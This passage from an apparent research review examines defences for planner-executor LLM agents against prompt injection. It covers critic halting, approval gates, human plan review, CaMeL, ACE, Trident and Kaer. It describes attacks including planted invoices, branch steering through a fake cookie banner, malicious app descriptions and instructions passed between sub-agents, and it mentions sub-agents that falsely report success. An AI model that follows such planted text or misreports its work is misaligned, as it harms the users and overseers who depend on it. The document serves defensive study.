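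A more likely explanation is that the proof assumes every corrupted plan does harm unless the controller halts it. In the experiment, two models judged whether the final plan achieved the attacker's goal, and about half of the attacks failed even when nothing halted them. If q is the share of attacks that succeed when nothing halts them, the success rate in a single round of review is closer to q × (1 − p_d × p_e). Setting q to 0.483 and p_e to 1 gives 14%. The measured rate with halting switched on was 10.8% (95% confidence interval 7% to 15%).

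The runs also had several rounds of review, each giving the controller another chance to halt. Wang accounts for this in his proof, deriving (1 − p_d × p_e)^T for T rounds, which shrinks as T grows. The 29% is therefore a lower bound for one round only. Wang lists the 10.8% result as confirming his prediction because it is below 29%, but a result below a lower bound contradicts the bound.

Wang did not measure p_e either. He set it by switching the controller between two modes, one that logged flags and continued and one that aborted on any flag it could read. He promises an estimate based on how often runs stopped unprompted, but does not provide one. To support his claim that existing frameworks ignore flags, he inspected the code of AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16 and tested his own re-creations of their loops. This supports a narrower claim, that those versions had no built-in way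 for a critic's flag to halt a run, though developers could add one in both.

The comparison is clean because the reviewer and the attacks stayed the same. Making the reviewer's flag trigger a halt cut the attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8% in a pool that included open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the rate fell from 26.4–58.0% to 0–2.0%. In the re-created AutoGen and LangChain loops, 24% and 31% of attacks still succeeded after the change.

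The attacker in these tests could write a step directly into the plan, which is plan tampering, and the experiment put the step back after every revision. This also explains why none of the 217 runs that Wang traced over ten rounds returned to a clean plan. When the attack came through tool output instead, without write access to the plan, it succeeded in only 1.8% of 110 runs with flags ignored. The rate was 12.3% on tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. The 48.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of what a supplier could achieve with a planted invoice. The 1.8% figure is not an upper limit either, since it comes from four fixed templates, and Ye and colleagues showed that success can rise sharply when an attacker changes the style of the text.

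Some flags never reached the controller in a usable form. With halting on, attacks still succeeded in 31.7% of runs with Grok-4.3 on a larger set of 200 tasks, and in 47.3% of runs with Grok-4 on AgentDojo. In each group, the controller found no readable safety flag in 87% of runs. Wang trained a small model to interpret vague or contradictory reviews, which reduced attack success on such reviews from 15.0% with keyword rules to 0.71%. An untrained version with a suitable prompt achieved 2.63%. The reviews were synthetic, and the trained model halted every harmless task for one type of ambiguity. A simpler approach is to require a fixed format for verdicts and halt on anything else, but this causes more interruptions.

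In Wang's test, self-review with a halt on any flag wrongly stopped only 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%). All four involved plans with cautious wording, such as a step to verify the user's permission. The rate does not apply to the other defences he compared.

### Which reviewer, and what does it read?

Wang compared four defences in 338 runs with halting switched on. In self-review, the planner's model checks its own plan. In cross-vendor review, another company's model does so. A restart discards a flagged plan and generates a new one, up to three times. Plan comparison aborts when the plan differs too much from a clean baseline, and it includes self-review as well. The attack success rates were:

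| Defence | All runs | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison with self-review | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Self-review | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Restart | 5.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Cross-vendor review | 10.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Wang attributes the poor result for cross-vendor review to companies training their models for safety in similar ways, so that the models miss the same things. The results for individual models suggest a simpler explanation, that Claude Opus 4.7 may have been a weak reviewer in this setup and GPT-5.5 a strong one, whoever wrote the plan. All the successful attacks under cross-vendor review were on GPT-5.5, whose plans Opus apparently reviewed, and Opus also missed 14.8% of the attacks on its own plans. GPT-5.5 missed none, either in its own plans or in those of the two Claude models. This reading is tentative,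 since each figure rests on fewer than 30 runs if Wang divided them evenly, but it fits the table better than a blind spot shared by all vendors.

Reviewers differ widely in how many harmful steps they catch. Wang also tested ten open-weight models on disguised harmful steps. On the steps chosen as hardest to detect, Gemma-3-12B missed 16% and R1-Llama-70B missed 99%. The larger model was the stronger planner, so planning ability is a poor guide to choosing a reviewer. Requiring the agent to halt when a reviewer flags a step achieves almost nothing if the reviewer misses nearly every harmful step.

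Plan comparison had the lowest overall rate, but its lead over self-review is uncertain. For Claude Haiku it did slightly worse than self-review alone. An additional reason to abort should not help the attacker, so differences of a few points are probably noise. The comparison is also insensitive to small changes. It uses Jaccard distance, the share of all distinct items in two sets that appear in only one of them, and aborts above 0.6. If the items are whole steps, adding one step to the five-step payment plan gives a distance of 1/6, or 0.17, which does not trigger an abort. Harmlessly rewording three of the five steps gives 6/8, or 0.75, which does. Wang reports no false-halt rate for plan comparison.

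Cross-vendor review came last here, but using a different model as the reference planner helped in PlanFlip. These results need not conflict, because the second model had a different job in each. PlanFlip's reference planner wrote its own plan from the goal without seeing the planted text, while the cross-vendor reviewer read the corrupted plan, including any wording the attacker had added to make the new step look legitimate. What a reviewer reads may therefore matter more than its vendor. PlanFlip does not establish this, because Wang did not test a reference planner with the same backbone and a clean context.

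Both kinds of comparison need a clean plan, which is easy to provide in an experiment. In the payment task, a reference planner that has not seen the document store may write a more general plan and trigger a false alarm. If it reads the store, it also reads the attacker's invoice. A clean reference is easiest to obtain when the planner can work from the clerk's request alone, but then the system can also lock the plan before any untrusted data arrives.

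None of the single checks held up against an attacker who could adapt to them.

### Making a halt cover every action

A binding review has to stop everything that depends on it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether approval gates in six open-source agent frameworks do this. A gate pauses a run before a sensitive action until a person decides. CrewAI offers review only after a tool has run. The other five (LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK) place the gate before the action, but each gate paused only its own branch of the work while an action running in parallel went ahead.

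Suppose the payment system starts steps 4 and 5 together and asks the clerk to approve step 4. While she is looking at the payment sheet, the email agent tells the suppliers that their money is on its way. She can still reject the payment but can't recall the emails. If the parallel action were a second payment, rejecting the first would not stop it.

Whether an action runs while a gate has paused the workflow depends on how the steps are arranged. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one gate. All 577 actions scheduled in the same round as the gate ran during the pause, and none of the 694 actions scheduled later did. The test used no language model, so it measures what the framework permits, not how often the problem arises. In a separate test with live models, an action got past the gate in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made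 changes one at a time and the problem did not appear, although planted text could cause it.

These findings also qualify Wang's statement that no deployed framework has an enforcement mechanism. Current frameworks do have gates, but these wait for a person rather than halting when a critic flags a problem, and they don't stop everything they should.

Khan's solution is a separate program that holds every action with an outside effect until someone decides whether to allow it. It blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change in the customer-service tests. This protection is guaranteed only if every such action goes through the program. A tool with its own route to the network or the file system could bypass it.

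An approval also has to apply to the action that actually runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the reviewer saw, and requires a new check if any of them change. Its monitor reads these details from a trusted record of events, not from the agent's description of its actions. The monitor also traces which earlier files went into the one the agent wants to send. If that history is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown", and the gate blocks the action as it would a violation. With one agent, the gate reduced the share of attacks that caused an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%.

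An agent can continue its task after a reviewer blocks an action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail model reviews each action proposed by an agent that operates a computer. If the model classifies an action as unsafe or unrelated to the task, the system blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, which then proposes another action. This may save useful work, but an attacker whose text is still in the agent's context gets another attempt.

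### Can people review plans?

Many systems give the final decision to a person. The closest evidence on plans comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people worked with a plan-and-execute assistant on six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Some could edit the plan before execution, some could intervene during execution, some could do both and some neither. The plans for three of the tasks contained flaws that came from the model rather than an attacker.

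Participants trusted most of the flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. They were scored on how well their trust matched each plan's real quality, and the group averages were between 0.03 and 0.27 for flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 for sound ones. One would expect these scores from people who trust nearly every plan they see.

Editing helped with one of the flawed plans, in which two transactions were combined into a single step and the agent carried out only one. Nobody got the right result without editing, while 10% to 13% did with it. But editing also made the three sound plans worse, lowering their average quality ratings from the maximum of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand and frustration. In the payment task, the clerk could remove the check against the supplier register herself if the approval screen invited her to improve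 the plan.

The information on the screen makes a large difference to what reviewers approve. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny proposed actions, and half of the 960 decisions were on unsafe requests. In one example, the user allows an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built several steps earlier from the raw invoice rows. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to a reviewer who can't see how the file was made.

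With an ordinary approval prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original restriction and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5%. When the screen also connected the relevant events and stated the combined effect of the action, the rate fell to 24.2%. That last reduction is uncertain, because after adjustment the 95% interval ran from a drop of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Between the ordinary prompt and the fullest screen, approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33.

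Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either that screen or the log. Reviewers in real use may well be less careful, since these volunteers had nothing else to do and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who has approved a hundred good payment runs has much less reason to look closely at the next one.

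A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the work is sound. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible tests did not catch. They resolved 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses with a rating, they put their confidence that the work met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, but experience with the programming language did. The study covered finished code, but a plausible plan gives a reviewer the same false reassurance.

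An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these groups are small.

Having the agent explain more does not reliably improve review. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they did not always read an agent's reasoning closely, because there was too much of it or it took too long. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting an agent's actions in three user studies. Hossain and colleagues report that one of the designs tested there helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence. A compromised agent can also use its explanations to deceive the reviewer. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues,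 2026) studied this kind of deception with 303 participants and recommends warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to verify.

The timing of approval is also a trade-off. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked confirming only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be no better than doing the job alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to move from approving each action to watching for trouble, which works only if they can see the trouble before an irreversible step.

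*VerificAgent* (2025) describes a test in which the material was short and the harm was plain. Of 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory, 13 got past two automated checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. Under one of the rules, the agent would never ask permission before deleting old versions of files, which a reviewer can recognise as dangerous without knowing anything about earlier steps. But a reviewer cannot recognise a false account number in a payment sheet without also seeing the number in the supplier register.

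## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

Reviewers have less to catch if attackers cannot change the plan. The planner can prevent such changes by committing to its tool calls before any part of the system reads text that an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant plans two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss, and leaves only the body of the email blank. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can change what the email contains, but it cannot change the recipient or add a third call.

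### Why planted text cannot add a step

The planner computes P(g, x) from the goal g and the context x. Suppose that x contains only trusted text, and that the tools later return the results r₁, r₂, and so on. Then

plan = P(g, x) = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where each t is a tool call, possibly with some arguments left open. No r appears in P(g, x), so two runs with the same goal, the same trusted context and the same random choices by the model produce the same list of calls, whatever the outsider wrote. The open arguments are different, because those of call tₖ may depend on r₁ to rₖ₋₁. An outsider who controls a result can therefore change what goes into a later call, or cause an error that ends the run, but cannot insert a call or change the order.

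Many plans also contain conditions and loops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) allows for these in its definition of control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if its tool calls stay within a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Tool results may decide which branch runs or how often a loop repeats. Someone who sends the company 20 invoices can therefore get 20 rows added to the payment sheet, but cannot make the agent do anything the program does not provide for.

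The guarantee fails if x contains planted text, if the planner runs again after reading a raw result, or if anything outside the plan can issue a tool call. Del Rosario and colleagues claim control-flow integrity for plan-and-execute agents in general but also endorse ReAct executors, which can read untrusted text within a step and then make calls outside the plan.

### The payment task with a fixed plan

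Suppose the planner receives only the clerk's request and writes the five steps as specific tool calls. The attacker can then no longer use the invoice to remove the check against the supplier register, send the payment sheet to a different desk or add an email.

A malicious invoice can still get a false account number into the sheet, which is then emailed to the payments desk as planned. Step 3 should expose the mismatch if ordinary code compares the numbers. If a model compares them, text copied from the invoice may cause it to report a match. Step 3 also only marks mismatches, and step 4 sends the sheet anyway, so the money is safe only if the payments desk holds back the marked rows. A better plan would take the account number only from the register, but control-flow integrity does not ensure that the planner will do this.

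False content can cause harm even when every address and account number is correct. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can turn that email into a phishing message. They recommend validating tool results, filtering outgoing text, asking a person to approve irreversible actions, and limiting each executor to the tools for its current step. They do not measure how much these controls help.

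A fixed plan also gives no protection if planted text has already reached the planner through a tool description, a stored note or a standing instruction, because the system then commits to the attacker's plan.

Some tasks cannot be planned completely in advance. If one invoice is an unreadable scan, an agent with a fixed plan can request a new copy only if the plan already includes that step.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

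In the simplest fixed-plan agent, the model that wrote the plan also reads the tool results to fill in the open arguments. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison described in April 2023 (Willison, 2025), divides this work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model with no tools.

In the payment task, the privileged model requests the amount on an invoice. The quarantined model finds it, and an ordinary program stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then request a row containing VAR1 without seeing its value, and the program fills in the value when the call runs. An instruction in the invoice can at most make the quarantined model return a wrong value.

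Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a variant with a separate quarantined model for each document. In their example, which is close to the payment task, each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. With a malicious file, an attacker can then only get that file counted as an invoice, which sending a real invoice would also achieve. Using a separate model for each invoice would also help in step 2, because text planted in an invoice could affect only that invoice's row. If one model read all the invoices together, text planted in one could change the account numbers for every supplier.

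The format of the answers matters if the privileged model can see them. A yes or no carries almost no information, but a short string may be enough to hold an instruction. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict description that limits method names to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because an attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name that short.

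### CaMeL: the plan as code, with a history for every value

Hiding a value from the planner does not make the value correct. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025, therefore also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the payment task, the main part might look like this:

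```
invoices = find_invoices(due="this week")
for invoice in invoices:
    supplier, amount = extract(invoice)
    account = register_lookup(supplier)
    add_row(sheet, supplier, amount, account)
send_email("payments desk", sheet)
```

Here `extract` calls the quarantined model. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, a special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy. A policy could refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

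Writing a good policy is hard. Xiang and colleagues examine CaMeL's policy for money transfers on the AgentDojo benchmark. It requires that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the details of the transfer. That would block a request to pay a genuine bill whose account number is in an attached invoice. But the policy does not restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page can inflate the payment.

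*Trident* (2026) reports the best current figures for CaMeL, from a comparison with its own system. The comparison used AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 909 attacked runs, and counted an attack as successful if the agent made the attacker's tool call. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 34.1% to zero, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 82.5% to 42.3%. The drop was smaller under attack, from 56.9% for the undefended agent to 46.4% with CaMeL.

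On AgentDojo, the undefended agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack, so CaMeL brought no measurable security gain and reduced the completion rate from 86.6% to 46.4%. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and well known. In ReplanInject, Trident's own benchmark, the planted text is part of the content the task requires, and 12.9% of attacks on the same undefended model succeeded.

### Information that escapes through branches

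Tags can miss information that affects which instructions run. Dongol gives an example where a plan branches on an answer from the quarantined model. Planted text makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, so anyone who can see which branch ran learns something about the notes, although no tagged value has left the system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related gap in CaMeL. A branch that does not run adds no tags, but the fact that it did not run can also reveal information. The paper concludes that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee for arbitrary agents that write code.

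An attacker can also use branches to cause harm, which is called branch steering. It is most serious for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a planner writes a complete plan for such an agent before the agent observes the screen. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo. The system retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications.

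The plan told the agent to deal with a cookie banner if one appeared. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as such a banner, and the quarantined model directed the planned click to the ad. The agent made only planned calls but still went to the attacker's website.

COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), restricts what the agent may do in each branch. It blocked every attack in its designers' benchmark. With the protection aimed at each group of attacks switched off, 174 of 199 attacks caused the intended harm. This shows that the protections prevent the harm, but not how well they would work against an attack the designers had not anticipated.

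CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness by checking the program, before it runs, against rules about the order of events. With such a rule, it could reject a payment plan that sends the sheet before comparing it with the register.

### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee also fails when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans. But the orchestrator inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent then wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an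 outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity if users can request ordinary combinations of calls, such as passing one tool's result to another. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and values from tools, which travel separately and stay hidden from it. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

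The evaluation covered five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked runs for each model and setting. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in each agent occurred only with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them crossed from one agent to another. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test shows little about how much protection the newest models gain from either defense.

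On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one more. These losses are much smaller than the 40-point losses that Trident's designers measured, but the two studies are not directly comparable because Peters-Gill and colleagues used different tasks and switched off CaMeL's security policies, which can block legitimate calls. Still, fixing a plan seems to reduce task success less as models get better at writing programs.

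### ACE: planning without seeing the tools

CaMeL's planner trusts the descriptions of its tools. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) instead assume that an attacker may control one or more installed apps, including their descriptions. They first attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier system that runs each app in its own isolated environment. IsolateGPT's planner reads the app descriptions and writes a plan, but the system keeps only the plan's list of apps. A second model, the execution manager, then chooses which app to run next after reading the previous app's raw output.

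In each demonstration, the user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps, one of them malicious:

- The malicious app's output claimed that fare apps were compromised. The execution manager stopped before running the honest app and reported a technical problem.
- The malicious app's output contained an instruction to overstate the competitor's price, and the execution manager passed the false price to the user.
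- The malicious app's description told the planner to leave out the competitor, and the planner did so.

Isolating the apps did not prevent any of this, because one app could still affect the other by influencing a model that read text from both.

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps app descriptions away from the model that decides the steps. An abstract planner sees the user's request but not the installed apps. It invents the functions it needs, such as a document loader and a summariser, and writes a program that uses them. A concrete planner then looks for an installed app to perform each function. It judges each possible pairing of function and app separately, so one app's description cannot make it reject another app. This would also block the attack by Yu and colleagues in which a database agent's description made the planner avoid the web-search agent.

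Before anything runs, ACE checks the program for forbidden flows of information. Each piece of data and each app has a security label. For example, if the program loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects the program. If several apps could do the job, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges. During execution, each app runs in its own container and receives only the data for its own call. The check on information flows depends on users labelling their data correctly, because ACE cannot detect a leak of mislabelled data.

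In the version of *ACE* presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, no attack succeeded in the 1,054 test cases of InjecAgent, a prompt-injection benchmark. ACE ran the app the user needed in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o and in 60.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attacker's app ran in 3 of 2,000 trials. ACE chose the app in all three because its description suited the task. Li and colleagues reasonably do not count these as injections, but a malicious app can evidently still be selected by appearing useful.

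ACE's perfect score on InjecAgent shows only that the attacker's app never ran, which ACE's design already guarantees unless the plan calls for that app. The benchmark does not check whether the answers are correct. A malicious taxi app that returned a plausible but false fare in the right format would pass every check.

To test ACE on tasks with checkable results, Li and colleagues used a tool-use benchmark from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. With GPT-4.1, ACE got the right final result in 95.0% of single-tool tasks, 80.0% of multi-tool tasks and 85.7% of database questions. Each request cost between 1 and 27 cents, and the cost was highest when the system had many tools to match.

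### The dispute over replanning

Xiang and colleagues consider replanning necessary for complex tasks. In their example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failed call and never finish, while one that can replan would read the current documentation and try the new address. Debugging is even harder with a fixed plan, since each error message determines what to look at next. A planner can add branches for a few likely problems but cannot cover every possible problem, and each branch gives an attacker a decision to influence.

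Beurer-Kellner and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they propose building agents for narrower jobs. The two groups agree on most of the facts. Xiang and colleagues accept that letting a model judge changes to the plan rules out a complete formal guarantee, and they aim to make attacks difficult instead. The groups disagree mainly over whether to limit the tasks an agent can do or accept less certainty about its security.

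AgentDojo makes a fixed plan look less limiting than it is. Xiang and colleagues say only 6 of its 97 tasks require replanning or a change of policy. The Trident paper cites a broader count of 20 tasks in which the data affects what the agent should do. Even by that count, a fixed plan is enough for most of the tasks.

In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, the request leaves part of the plan to the content the agent reads. For example, one request asks the agent to do whatever a caterer's email requires and pay from the team account. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

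The Trident paper attributes this to the fixed plan, but its breakdown suggests that other parts of CaMeL contributed. Of 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, some of them under attack, CaMeL completed 116. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract the information. A strict policy might also stop the payment program above from using the account number. The number comes from the trusted register, but the supplier's name on the invoice determines which entry the program looks up. A better policy might let some of the 574 blocked runs finish without replanning.

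### Letting the planner learn a little

Trident allows replanning but limits what the planner can learn from untrusted text. The planner sends questions to a quarantined model and sees an answer only if it comes from a fixed set of options. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among eight suppliers costs three, since log₂ 8 = 3. Other values, such as the amount on an invoice, stay hidden. The administrator sets one budget for these answers, β, and another, σ, for feedback such as whether a call succeeded. Trident's designers prove that an attacker can choose among at most

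2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, the attacker has no choice at all, which is the guarantee of a fixed plan without branches.

In practice this bound is very loose. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 bits for feedback, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences. In the main tests, the budgets were set so high that they never stopped a run, so the security results came from the hidden values, the policies and the user's approval.

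The policies suit the payment task well. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a third model that sees only trusted inputs selects rules from a library the administrator wrote. One rule allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account from the company's own supplier records. The system looks up the account number there and fills it in. A false invoice can then determine which registered supplier the agent pays and how much, up to the limit, but it cannot introduce a new account. If a call breaks the task's rules but not the administrator's, the system asks the user.

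The table compares the systems on ReplanInject when the user approves every such request, which is the worst case for security. The first figure in each cell is the share of attacked tasks completed, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% / 68.1% | 58.9% / 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% / 0.0% | 8.8% / 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% / 0.1% | 3.3% / 0.0% |
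| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% / 6.5% | 75.2% / 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% / 4.1% | 64.4% / 3.4% |

FIDES calls its planner again after every step but hides untrusted values from it. With user approvals, it completed more tasks than Trident when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs. After that point, the user was the only safeguard. Progent updates its permissions after reading raw tool results. When users approved every update, attacks succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs.

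No attack on Trident succeeded on this benchmark if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. If users instead approved about a quarter of such requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the best screen, roughly 1% of the attacks in the table would succeed. An automated search for stronger attacks, together with attacks designed against Trident, raised the worst-case rate with GPT-4.1 to 10.0%.

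The flexibility is still limited. On the 18 tasks where the content decides which actions to take, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs, depending on the model. It also cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent. A request such as "do what this email says" may have no technical solution, because the attacker's instruction looks just like the ones the user asked the agent to follow. When users approved everything, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on such tasks succeeded.

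Other proposals let the agent read everything. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses an isolated planner to write a reference plan from the user's request and another model to check the agent's actions against that plan. This takes two extra model calls. An attacker may also be able to plant text in the action details that the checking model reads, although strict formats make this harder. *SecPO* (2026) instead trains the model to ignore planted instructions while still using the surrounding data. In one example, the model found a pair of shoes rated 3.2, below the user's threshold, and correctly bought a better-rated pair. The trained model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, completed 43 of 60 tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark, the same number as before training. Training therefore avoids the loss of completed tasks seen with CaMeL, but it does not guarantee that a new kind of attack will fail.

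### Replanning from a fixed list of problems

Some of the researchers who built ACE have since turned to replanning. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan fixed in advance has to cover so many possibilities that it becomes either too complicated to analyse or too permissive. In their system, a sub-agent that cannot finish its step picks the reason from a fixed list. The planner receives that reason but none of the text the sub-agent writes.

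For example, if the search agent found an unreadable scan, it could report that its tools cannot decode it. The list includes possible repairs, such as a new step that converts the file. The planner can make only seven kinds of change, such as adding a step or reassigning one to another agent, and cannot alter completed steps. Before the run continues, a program checks that the new plan uses only permitted capabilities and sends results only to permitted agents.

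Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require replanning. Each attacked run included one malicious sub-agent, which has much more access than someone who sends an invoice. They compared Kaer with a version that sends the planner a free-text explanation of the failure, and with two other systems, Magentic-One and ControlValve. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply and has no defence. ControlValve fixes in advance which agents may call one another and what instructions they may receive. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, then the share of 820 attacked runs in which the attacker's objective succeeded.

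| System | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3% / 7.7% | 65.7% / 12.0% | 41.4% / 20.1% |
| Kaer with free text | 74.3% / 24.3% | 60.0% / 23.7% | 51.4% / 27.7% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% / 30.2% | 34.3% / 19.6% | 54.3% / 21.3% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% / 65.0% | 78.6% / 52.2% | 84.3% / 49.9% |

The comparison between the two versions of Kaer is the most direct measurement of how free-text replanning affects security and task completion. With GPT-5.6-Sol, free text tripled the attack success rate and raised task completion by ten points. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it doubled the attack success rate without increasing task completion. Each completion figure comes from only 70 runs, so small differences may be noise. However, Kaer's task completion was 13 to 43 points lower than Magentic-One's.

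Much of that loss occurs because the fixed list that keeps an attacker's instructions from reaching the planner also blocks information needed to finish the task. For example, a sub-agent may find that the missing figures are on a particular web page but have no way to report which page to the planner.

The list also cannot show whether a report is true. A malicious sub-agent can claim that it lacks a capability to get its work moved to another agent, or return "Done" without doing anything. Other attacks on Kaer avoided replanning. The malicious sub-agent reported success and put an instruction in its output, and the orchestrator passed the output to another sub-agent, which followed the instruction. Adding a model that checks each output raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8% in tests with both GPT models.

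## How harmful instructions spread between sub-agents, and what contains them

Some attacks on Kaer succeeded because the orchestrator passed one sub-agent's output to another, which followed an instruction in it. Those attacks started with a malicious sub-agent, but an honest one can also pass on planted instructions. A sub-agent asked to report what a document contains will often include any instructions planted there.

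Suppose the planner in the payment task works only from the clerk's request, so the search agent is the first to read the attacker's invoice. The search agent can read the document store but can't send email or change the payment sheet. Its report to the orchestrator repeats the invoice's claim that the supplier has changed banks and that the payments desk needs to know today. The report arrives as one block of text, so the orchestrator can't tell which sentences the search agent wrote and which it copied from the invoice. The orchestrator treats the claim as a finding and asks the email agent to inform the payments desk. The email agent has permission to write to the desk, and the request comes from its own orchestrator, so it sends the message.

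Every agent stayed within its permissions, but the attacker, who could only send the company an invoice, has now written to the payments desk in the company's name.

### The confused deputy

The email agent in this example is a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the party behind a request and uses it for that party without checking whether they have it too. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where a computing company kept its billing records. A customer with no access to those records gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

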